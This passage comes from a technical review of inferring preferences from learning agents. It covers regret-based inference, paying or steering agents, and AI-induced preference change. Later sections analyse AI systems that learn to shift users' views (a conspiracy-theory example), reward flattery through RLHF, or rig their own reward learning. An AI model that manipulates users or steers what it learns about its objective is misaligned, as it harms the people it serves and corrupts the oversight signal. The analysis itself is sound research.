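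When the agents take turns updating, each update can only raise the shared reward. There are finitely many policies, so the process must stop at a pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone. Because neither agent sees the whole state, the proof also requires that what each agent does see leads it to the same decisions as full information would.

A stronger condition guarantees that the two agents reach the best equilibrium within two rounds of updates. The condition is that one of them has a policy that is best whatever the other does. That agent adopts the policy at its first turn, and the other then chooses its best response. The filing example doesn't meet this condition, because the better way for each agent to file depends on how the other files.

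Su and colleagues generated 1,000 random models of this kind. Only 150 met the strong condition and 516 met the condition about information, yet 652 reached the best equilibrium from different starting points. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, but about a third of the models failed this test even though the patient and robot had identical goals.

Failure to reach the best equilibrium may do little harm. In the one failure that the researchers describe in detail, the pair settled at a value of 9.81 when the best available was 9.99, a loss of about 2%. Letting the robot choose a random action 10% of the time was enough for the pair to reach the better equilibrium. But in the filing example, the worse convention loses 40% and random experiments don't help, so neither a small loss nor an escape through random actions is guaranteed. We can't tell from these simulations which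 case is more typical of real assistants.

They also leave out much of what makes assistance difficult. No real patients took part, and the simulated patient always found the exact best response. The robot knew the reward function, whereas in value learning it would have to infer the reward from a patient who was adapting to the robot. Real patients also adapt while the robot is still updating.

### How independent learners do in practice

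Independent learning often works well despite the lack of general guarantees. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared standard single-agent algorithms with methods designed for several agents in four simulated environments, repeating each experiment with five random seeds.

When the trained algorithms played the video game Pong against one another, the best player was an algorithm that explicitly models its opponent, but an independent learner called a deep Q-network came a close second. Only these two won more than half their games. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, the same independent learner outperformed several multi-agent methods, but not the best one. In a task where each agent knew only the other's destination, most independent learners did worse than the multi-agent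 methods, though one with a memory of past observations matched them.

The exception was a chase in which three predators pursued a faster prey. The independent learners became competent individually but did not learn to cooperate with their allies or compete with their enemies.

Lee and colleagues suggest why the other games were easier. In Pong, a player can do well by following the ball, however the opponent plays. In Space Invaders, the two players can move past each other and do not need to coordinate. The other agent keeps changing in both games, but this has little effect on what the learner should do, so $d$ in the earlier error bound is small.

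The tests also favored independent learners more than the name suggests. Lee and colleagues trained one neural network on the experience of all agents with the same observations and actions, so those agents' policies could not diverge as those of separate learners might. In the chase, the predators and the prey had separate networks, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the mixture of allies and enemies and how much from separate training.

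In all four environments, the researchers measured rewards and wins, but not whether the policies had stopped changing. Those measures are enough to tell whether an agent plays Pong well, but a high score does not show that the players have reached equilibrium. An observer needs to know this to infer the players' goals with a method that assumes equilibrium.

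## Can objectives be inferred from agents that never reach equilibrium?

Agents who keep adjusting to one another may never reach equilibrium, but many learning rules still keep their average regret low. An observer can therefore infer the agents' objectives by assuming low regret instead of optimal or equilibrium play. For each candidate reward function, the observer calculates the regret an agent's choices would have caused if that function were the true one, and rejects the candidates that imply too much.

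### From a regret bound to an interval

Suppose an agent picks option B in 10% of rounds and option A in the rest, and has average regret of at most 0.02. Let $\Delta$ be how much more A is worth than B. If A is better, the agent lost $\Delta$ in a tenth of the rounds, so $0.1\,\Delta \le 0.02$ and $\Delta$ is at most 0.2. If B is better, the agent lost the difference in nine tenths of the rounds, so the difference is at most 0.02/0.9. Together,

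$$-0.022 \le \Delta \le 0.2$$

A Boltzmann model would produce a single estimate from the same record, but that estimate depends on $\beta$, and is 0.11 at $\beta = 20$ and 0.055 at $\beta = 40$. The interval is less precise, but it holds for any learning rule that meets the regret bound.

More data may not narrow the range for A's advantage over B, because a good learner tries B less often as its regret falls. If B's share drops to 1% and the regret bound to 0.002, the lower limit rises to about −0.002 but the upper limit is still 0.2. The observer becomes more certain that A is not worse than B, but learns nothing more about how much better A is. This fits the finding of Abdel Sadek and colleagues that watching a no-regret learner reveals only the best action.

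The other agents can keep changing too, provided the observer records what they did. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, write the agent's unknown preferences as a parameter $v$ and call a pair $(v, \epsilon)$ *rationalizable* if, for every fixed action $a'$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[R^i(a',\, a_t^{-i};\, v) - R^i(a_t^i,\, a_t^{-i};\, v)\right] \le \epsilon$$

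The *rationalizable set* contains all such pairs, so it shows which preferences are possible at each level of regret.

Take Ana and Ben's lunches again, with both periods pooled. They ate together in the canteen on 38% of days and in the park on 38%. On 12% of days Ana was in the canteen and Ben in the park, and on 12% it was the other way round. If Ana has no regret about not always choosing the canteen, or not always choosing the park, then

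$$0.12\,\delta_1 + 0.38\,\delta_2 \le 0, \qquad -0.38\,\delta_1 - 0.12\,\delta_2 \le 0$$

So $\delta_1$ is positive, and $\delta_2$ is negative and between about 0.3 and 3.2 times as large. The observer can conclude that Ana wants to be where Ben is, without knowing $\beta$ or when Ben changed his habits. The theory that she just likes the canteen ($\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.8$), which fitted the first period perfectly, now implies a regret of 0.4 a day. Setting both values to zero always fits too, because someone who doesn't care where they eat never has any regret, so the overall scale has to come from other information.

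Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) also infer a set of payoffs instead of one estimate in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, but they assume two players in an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium. The regret condition doesn't require the players to be near equilibrium.

### What advertisers' bids reveal

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to auctions for advertising space beside search results, where money supplies the scale. An advertiser enters a bid per click. A higher bid brings more clicks at a higher cost. The search engine sees the bids but not $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser. If switching to a fixed bid $b'$ would have changed the average number of clicks by $\Delta P(b')$ and the average cost by $\Delta C(b')$, the regret condition becomes

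$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \epsilon$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for \$30 more, and a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved \$20. If the advertiser has no regret, they must value a click at between \$2 and \$3. If they may have up to \$5 of regret a day, the interval widens to between \$1.50 and \$3.50. Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly, since the estimation error shrinks almost as fast with more data as it does for a comparable equilibrium method.

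The data covered one week of bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing from nine accounts in a single industry. The researchers chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these probably used bidding software. For each advertisement, they selected the value that implied the smallest regret relative to the best fixed bid. In a typical account, about 30% of the advertisements had almost no regret, and the rest had regrets spread fairly evenly up to 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value.

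Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the high-regret advertisements were still in a learning phase. But nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so the data could not show whether the 60% figure was right. Choosing the value with the smallest regret can also underestimate the bidder's regret, because bids that are foolish at the true value may look sensible at another.

### Testing the method on people

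In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned each participant a random value of 21 to 45 coins per click, so they could check inferred values against the true ones. The 120 participants bid in groups of five, in one auction per second for 25 minutes. They never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even in auctions where bidding one's true value was always the best strategy.

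In those auctions, the regret-based estimates were off by 23.4%, the same as averaging each person's bids. Under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, the regret-based error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. The regret-based method was therefore at least as accurate with a weaker assumption, though only its advantage over the method with the 30.6% error was statistically significant.

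However, the errors were uneven. In the second half of the session, people with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half, though they had little to lose in absolute terms. The low-value bidders should have accepted the worst positions, but they kept trying to win. The regret method therefore overestimated how much they valued clicks, by 37% on average for the lowest value under the common payment rule. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the bidders' education or character can't explain the gap.

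Nisan and Noti got better estimates by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. They explored this idea further in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017).

### Learning preferences by paying

Once an agent has stopped trying B, a payment for choosing B can make it worth trying again. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a *principal* who sees what the agents do and can add payments to their rewards, but doesn't know their utilities. The agents may use any no-regret algorithm.

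Trying different payments for B until the agent switches can mislead the principal about the agent's preferences. Suppose A is worth 0.3 more than B, and the principal pays 1 for B for 100 rounds. The agent learns to pick B, which ends up 70 ahead. The principal then cuts the payment to 0.1, so A is now better by 0.2 a round. But an agent that chooses by total reward will stay with B for another 350 rounds, and the principal may conclude that a payment of 0.1 is enough to make B preferable. The agent still satisfies the no-regret condition, because its regret for not having played A was −70 when the payment was cut, so it could lose 70 before its regret became positive.

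Zhang, Chen and colleagues solve this by treating the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the agent tries to maximise its utility plus payment and the principal tries to minimise that total. The principal starts by paying 1 for each of $m$ actions. After every round, it lowers the payment for the actions the agent favoured and raises the others, keeping each payment between 0 and 2 and their sum at $m$. The principal needs only a record of the agent's behaviour to do this.

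To see why it works, shift the utilities $u_a$ so that they sum to zero. The principal could have made every action worth exactly 1 by paying $1 - u_a$ for it. Because the principal's own regret is low, the agent's average reward can't be much above 1. Because the agent's regret is low too, no single action would have earned it much more than that. If $\bar p_a$ is the average payment offered for action $a$, and $r$ is the two average regrets added together, then for every action

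$$u_a + \bar p_a \le 1 + r$$

These totals add up to $m$ across the $m$ actions, so none of them can be far below 1 either. Each average payment is therefore close to $1 - u_a$, which is lower for actions the agent values more. In the example, the principal offers about 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B on average. If $r$ is 0.01, its estimate of A's advantage must lie between 0.28 and 0.32. The payments may keep cycling, as in matching pennies, but the principal can still estimate the agent's utilities from their averages.

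With several agents, an action's value to one agent depends on what the others do. The principal therefore studies one agent at a time, for each combination of the others' actions. It sends every other agent a signal naming an action and pays 2 for taking it, which outweighs any difference in utility because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent under study gets a special signal and faces the payment scheme above. The proof requires each agent to have low regret under each signal separately. Otherwise an agent could build up negative regret while following instructions, then behave arbitrarily while being studied.

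If $M$ is the number of combinations of everyone's actions, the method learns all the utilities to within $\epsilon$ in

$$\frac{M^{O(1)}}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds, meaning some fixed power of $M$ divided by $\epsilon^2$. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this dependence on $\epsilon$ when the agents' total regret may grow as $\sqrt{T}$, because small mistakes by an agent look just like small differences in its utility. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduce the power of $M$ to one. They also extend the approach to games with several stages, where the principal sees only how each game actually went.

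The principal recovers the game only up to *strategic equivalence*. Adding the same amount to the payoffs of all of an agent's actions doesn't change its behaviour, so that amount cannot be inferred from behaviour. The principal could use payments to establish that Ana prefers the canteen by 1 when Ben is there and the park by 1 when he is not, but not whether she has better days when Ben goes to the canteen or the park. An assistant could therefore predict all her choices without knowing which of Ben's habits would be better for her.

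### From learning to steering

Once the principal knows the agents' utilities, it can *steer* them towards an outcome that it prefers. In the filing example, the person and the assistant were stuck filing by date, which was worth 6, although filing by project was worth 10. Suppose someone promises each of them 7 for filing by project on any day when the other files by date. Each then does better by filing by project, whatever the other does. Once both have switched, no payment is due, and the new convention holds without the promise.

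Zhang, Chen and colleagues combine the two stages, learning the utilities first and then steering. The principal's average result after payments comes within an amount proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ of the best it could guarantee if it had known the game from the start. Yorulmaz and Başar alternate between learning and steering, and their average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving them can take 256 times as many rounds.

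The goal here is the principal's. Pursuing it happened to help both agents in the example, but a principal who preferred filing by date could use the same technique to keep them filing that way.

### Leaders who can act but not pay

Without payments, a leader can influence a learner only through its own actions, and the learner's low regret is no longer enough to reveal its preferences. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the leader might use, there is a no-regret learner against which the leader does well in one game but loses a constant amount per round in the other, compared with the best policy it could have committed to. This happens even if the leader knows that it is in one of these two games. It could steer the learner if it knew which one, so the obstacle is working out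 the learner's payoffs.

Knowing more about the learner's algorithm can remove the obstacle. If a learner with two actions always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last move, the direction of each shift shows which response is better, so the leader can search for the point where the learner is indifferent. If the learner follows a known gradient-type rule with known step sizes, its updates reveal its payoffs up to strategic equivalence and an overall scale, much as in the methods of Jacq and Ramponi. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also cite a result that a leader can learn to steer agents that have low regret over every stretch of time, not just overall. Such agents can't use earlier gains to offset later losses, as the agent in the payment example did.

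*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies another alternative to payments, in which a moderator without direct control over incentives learns agents' utilities by making recommendations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the agents in that paper respond optimally in each round, which is a stronger assumption than low regret.

A leader can fail even when followers respond perfectly, if it meets a different type of follower each time. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) construct games in which the leader's only profitable policies lie in a tiny region and the followers' responses look the same everywhere else, so the leader has to search without guidance. If the followers' payoffs take 32 bits to write down, the leader's total loss can be on the order of $2^{64}$. When the leader also learns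 each follower's type after meeting it, the researchers' algorithm limits the loss to about $\sqrt{T}$ growth over $T$ rounds. The larger loss is a worst case, but a service that logs anonymous choices from many users also doesn't know which type of user made each choice.

### Followers who mislead

No-regret learners treat the other agents' responses as events they do not influence, as *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes. But a person may realise that their choices affect what the observer does next, and choose accordingly.

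*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) gives a small example in which the leader moves first. Each cell shows the leader's reward followed by the follower's.

| | Follower picks X | Follower picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader picks 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always picks X, so the leader learns to pick 1 and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead answers 1 with Y and 2 with X, the leader earns 0.1 from picking 1 and 0.2 from picking 2, so it learns to pick 2 and the follower gets 1. Compared with always picking X, the follower loses 0.05 in each early round when the leader picks 1, and later gains 0.9 a round. The follower has to know the leader's rewards to plan this.

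A regret test would not detect the trick, because once the leader has settled on 2, X is the follower's best response and the follower's average regret falls towards zero.

People can also mislead observers by misreporting their objectives to their own software agents. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) analyse users who each tell a no-regret agent what they want and let it play for them. In one case, two firms have production costs of 0.5 per unit. If both report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If only one firm reports a cost of 0.375, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the misreporting firm earns 1/32. When both firms misreport strategically, they settle on reports of 0.4 and each earns only 1/50. An observer who analysed the agents' play perfectly would then infer the cost the agents were given, 0.4, rather than the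 firms' true cost of 0.5.

How much strategic behaviour limits learning depends on the game. In one known result, a seller facing a single patient buyer with a fixed value for the product cannot earn more by adapting prices to the buyer's choices than by repeating the best single price, because the buyer can turn down a good price today to get a lower one tomorrow. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) proves that this case is unusual. In randomly generated leader–follower games, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. The leader must still know how likely each type is and commit in advance to how it will use what it learns.

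### Could this work with people?

The bidding experiment suggests that low regret describes some people well and others poorly. If two options differ by 0.3 but $r$ is 0.1, the payment method guarantees only that its estimate lies between 0.1 and 0.5. An observer who assumes too little regret may rule out the true preferences. Low regret under each separate signal is a further requirement, because people carry lessons and moods from one situation to another.

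The method also takes many rounds. For one agent with two options and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 1,200 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so reducing the payments can't make learning cheap.

An employer or an online marketplace may already have the right to set people's incentives, but a personal assistant usually doesn't. A person who agrees to let an assistant study their preferences has not agreed to let it steer them. People who know how the payments work also have a reason to mislead the assistant. If it pays more for tasks that someone seems to dislike, they may avoid a task they enjoy until the pay goes up.

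These methods don't require a fixed policy, but they still require fixed preferences. Nekipelov and colleagues assume that a click is worth the same to an advertiser throughout the week, and suspect that a few odd estimates arose because that value had changed. The payment proof likewise compares the average of all payments with a single utility for each action.

If the person who switched desk layouts halfway through 100 mornings really did reverse their preference, an observer who assumes one fixed preference and allows an average regret of 0.02 will conclude that the layouts differ in value by at most 0.04, however strongly the person felt each morning. Payments could even cause such a reversal, if someone paid to help a neighbour starts to think of it as a job.

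## Do people's preferences change in response to AI, and which should then be learned?

Using an AI system can change what a person wants, making earlier estimates of their preferences out of date. The designer then has to detect the change and decide which version of the preferences the system should learn. Recent experiments show that people's choices shift after a few minutes or weeks with a chatbot, but in many cases they may have learned something about chatbots while their preferences stayed the same.

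### Choices after weeks with a chatbot

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to discuss a personal issue with an AI and, separately, with a person. The table gives the results for the 981 people in the final analysis.

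| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall shift towards AI was small, at 0.12 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The non-personal group hardly changed, so daily use alone does not explain the shift. After adjusting for people's initial answers, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

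The study had no group without AI, and only 1,394 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the four weeks. The groups in the final analysis also started at 31.6% and 20.2%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce if the groups were of similar size. Uneven dropout could explain that gap and could also have biased the changes.

The shift may depend on how the chatbot behaves as well as on the topic. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot. The first group's chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it actively affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The second group's stayed neutral, and the third group's challenged the user's views. A fourth group had no chatbot.

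People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to their assigned chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group ($d = 0.19$). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70, $d = 0.20$), but it did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

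The advice result is weak evidence that preferences changed, because the groups rated different chatbots. Someone whose preferences had not changed could still be more inclined to consult a chatbot they found more understanding. The satisfaction result is more suggestive, since everyone rated their own social life and random assignment should have made the groups' social lives similar at the start. Perhaps the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort ($d = 0.18$).

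However, Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. They also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, because affirmation and neutrality should differ most in those cases. The effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations.

### Wanting something new or learning something

A change in someone's choices can reflect a change in their preferences ($\theta_t$), in their knowledge ($k_t$), or in how they turn preferences into answers. Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments help separate preferences from knowledge because they also measured beliefs. The 944 people in the main analysis recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them, largely at random, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other.

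Talking to the AI greatly raised people's opinion of the emotional support it could give ($d = 0.91$). Afterward, those who had first wanted a human rated its support about as highly as those who chose AI had rated it beforehand. For a future experience, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

Most of that gap seems to come from the human conversations. Going by the numbers in each group, 67.7% of the people assigned to an AI and 62.2% of those assigned to a human had wanted an AI beforehand. The share wanting an AI therefore rose by about 2 points after talking to an AI and fell by about 17 points after talking to a human. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after were not identical. But people also found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected ($d = 1.02$).

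A simple explanation is that people always wanted support without judgement and were learning where to get it. Their beliefs about support and judgement were also the best predictors of their initial choices. If this explanation is right, their preferences $\theta$ stayed constant while their beliefs $k_t$ changed, and their later choices are better evidence of what they want. The month-long experiment tracked only choices, so its results could reflect a change in either preferences or beliefs. A test for changed preferences would have to keep beliefs constant, for example by studying people who already knew the chatbot well, or ask people directly whether they now care less about being judged.

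People's answers can also change when neither their preferences nor their knowledge do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) fixed the reward function by teaching participants the scoring rules of a delivery game and checking that they understood them. Participants then compared short stretches of driving.

Suppose each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 50. A van starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a reward of −1. In the other it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a reward of −3. The first clip earns more reward, but the highest total the van can still reach is 36 after the first clip and 40 after the second, so the second shows better decisions. A person could prefer either clip under the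 same reward function, depending on how they interpret the question.

The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare the rewards earned within the clips. This rule predicted 54.8% of the answers to "Which path do you prefer?" and 65.2% of the answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Training people to apply the rule raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 75.5%, and showing them each clip's total reward raised it from 48.6% to 75.3%.

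Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect, probably because people already tended to judge the clips that way. Each wording or training condition had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual judgements, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results. The experiment that displayed the totals is more convincing because it had about 40 people per condition.

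In most of these experiments, a better match between people's answers and the assumed model also produced better learned reward functions. One exception was the training for immediate rewards, where the random clips lacked some comparisons that the learning method needed. The same effect can mislead a developer who rewords a question halfway through collecting data, because the change in answers might look like preference drift even though people still want the same things.

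When a preference is weak, it may not exist before the person expresses it, so there may be no settled $\theta$ for a question to reveal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing an option can also make people like it more, mostly when they were unsure beforehand.

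### Stated wishes that lasted

Broad wishes about AI behaviour appear more stable than choices about whom to confide in. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people from 52 countries who had written short statements in November 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their statements about 22 months later, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the statements still held. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

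Almost half (46.8%) edited their statements, though mostly in small ways. A wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

People can easily agree with their own earlier statements, and they might have written something different from scratch. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what AI use caused. But if heavier use often overturned people's broad wishes, more of them would probably have disowned their statements.

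This doesn't contradict the chatbot experiments. Someone could have wanted an honest, polite AI in both 2023 and 2025 and still become more willing to tell it about a divorce.

Kirk and colleagues also provide a measure of the noise in stated preferences. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and the conversation they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. A study that rated options one year and ranked them the next could therefore find many changed favourites even if nobody's preferences had changed.

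Few studies observe people and AI systems adapting to each other. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Of the 50 works, seven showed mutual adaptation and only 11 observed more than one episode of interaction. The review concerns collaboration in general and includes theory and benchmarks, so these numbers are only a rough guide to research on preference change. In the three-week sycophancy experiment, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so only the people could adapt over that time.

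### When later approval outweighs an earlier objection

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that knowing someone's preferences accurately at every moment does not determine what an assistant should do.

In a dynamic reward MDP, the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A policy is optimal with respect to a given $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total of $R_\theta$ over all $H$ steps, with every step scored by that same $R_\theta$ even after the person has changed. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach.

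Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the next at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. No policy is best by both the original and the influenced Bob's standards, because the original Bob never wants to be shown this material, even if he would come to like it, while the influenced Bob always does.

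Assume that doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

| Whose evaluation counts | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

The middle row is the *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's evaluation at that time. Over $H$ steps, influencing Bob earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, which is zero for two steps and positive for three or more. The system can learn to change Bob's mind without having that as an explicit aim, because his changing evaluations are part of the environment that determines its reward, and an effective learner finds the actions that increase that reward.

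Carroll and colleagues prove that influence is optimal over a long enough period in a wider class of problems, where the person can change once, irreversibly, and the transitions are deterministic. The result holds if the changed person's approval can average more per step than the best the unchanged person would ever give. For example, an average advantage of 0.1 a day would make up for a one-off loss of 100 after 1,000 days.

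Under one definition, an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. The influence may still be good for the person. For example, a tutor changes what students enjoy, and most students would be glad of the change.

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user thinks at that moment. Standard RLHF is closer to the bottom row of the table. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that misleads or flatters them has already influenced them by the time they judge it.

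There is some evidence that these signals reward flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than models without this training. After controlling for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said that it understood them and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

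Making the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A system that looks one or two steps ahead would gain nothing by influencing Bob, but it might show people clickbait, which gets an immediate click and damages their trust later. A system that planned further ahead would take that damage into account, but it would also have time to benefit from slow forms of influence.

### Keeping the initial preferences

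A system that learns a person's preferences at the start and optimises those throughout can lock the person into them, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. For the original Bob, this approach gives the sensible result that the system does nothing. But if the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he changed his mind by chance, the system would try to change it back.

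The same thing could happen with a therapy chatbot that learns its objective from a client who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns after the client has begun to question them. Relearning the reward function every month may not help, because a person the system has kept in the same state will express the same preferences again, and the new data would appear to confirm the old estimate.

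Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it without encouragement, and he will hate it if he becomes a poet. A system that optimises his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences as a side effect, even though he will then rate every step at −10.

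### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
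| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
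| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no planning ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction by the system. It then picks an allowed policy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Under any of the other seven, the system can adopt a policy that some version of the person considers worse than inaction.

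ParetoUD would allow a tutor if the student would prefer having one to having none, both before and after being taught. But the original Bob objects to any influence, so in his case it allows only inaction. Inaction can also be hard to define. A news feed, for example, has to put something at the top, and even listing stories by date affects what people come to care about.

The same influence can look good in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose a man dreads swimming lessons and rates the first at −100, but comes to love them and rates each later one at +100. If he stops going, the dread returns. Many people would say a friend should encourage him to start. His case has the same rewards and transition probabilities as Bob's, so no rule that uses only those can distinguish the two.

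Part of the difference is probably that the swimmer has learned what swimming is like, while Bob has acquired false beliefs. In a dynamic reward MDP, $\theta$ includes beliefs as well as preferences, so the model doesn't show which changed. If Bob's evaluations would revert once he learned the truth, that would be a good reason to give less weight to his approval as a conspiracy theorist. Cases like Alice's are harder, because she may know all the relevant facts both times and simply care less about her health than she used to.

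### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that learns its reward function while acting has a related problem, because it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, give two conditions that prevent this. Let $\rho(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if its expected conclusion does not depend on the agent's policy. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every $R$,

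$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}[\rho(R \mid h)] = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi'}[\rho(R \mid h)]$$

where the expectation uses the agent's own initial beliefs about its environment. The agent can still learn, but it cannot expect any policy to push the result in a chosen direction.

Take a radio service that plays music for a trial week, then asks the listener whether they prefer pop or jazz and accepts the answer as its objective. It has a better pop library, so it can score 10 with a pop listener but only 6 with a jazz listener. After a balanced week, 40% of listeners say pop. The service therefore expects to score

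$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.6$$

Suppose it could instead fill the week with pop hits. This would lower its score by 1 whatever the listener prefers, but 90% of listeners would then say pop. Its expected score would be

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 5 = 8.6$$

The service scores higher by its own measure, even though the pop week is a pure loss under both possible objectives. Armstrong and colleagues show that such learning processes can lead an agent to choose actions that are worse under every reward function it is considering. An agent may also refuse to learn if it expects the answer to give it a harder objective.

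The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This means that it learns about the reward only by learning facts about the environment:

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\, \eta(R \mid \mu)$$

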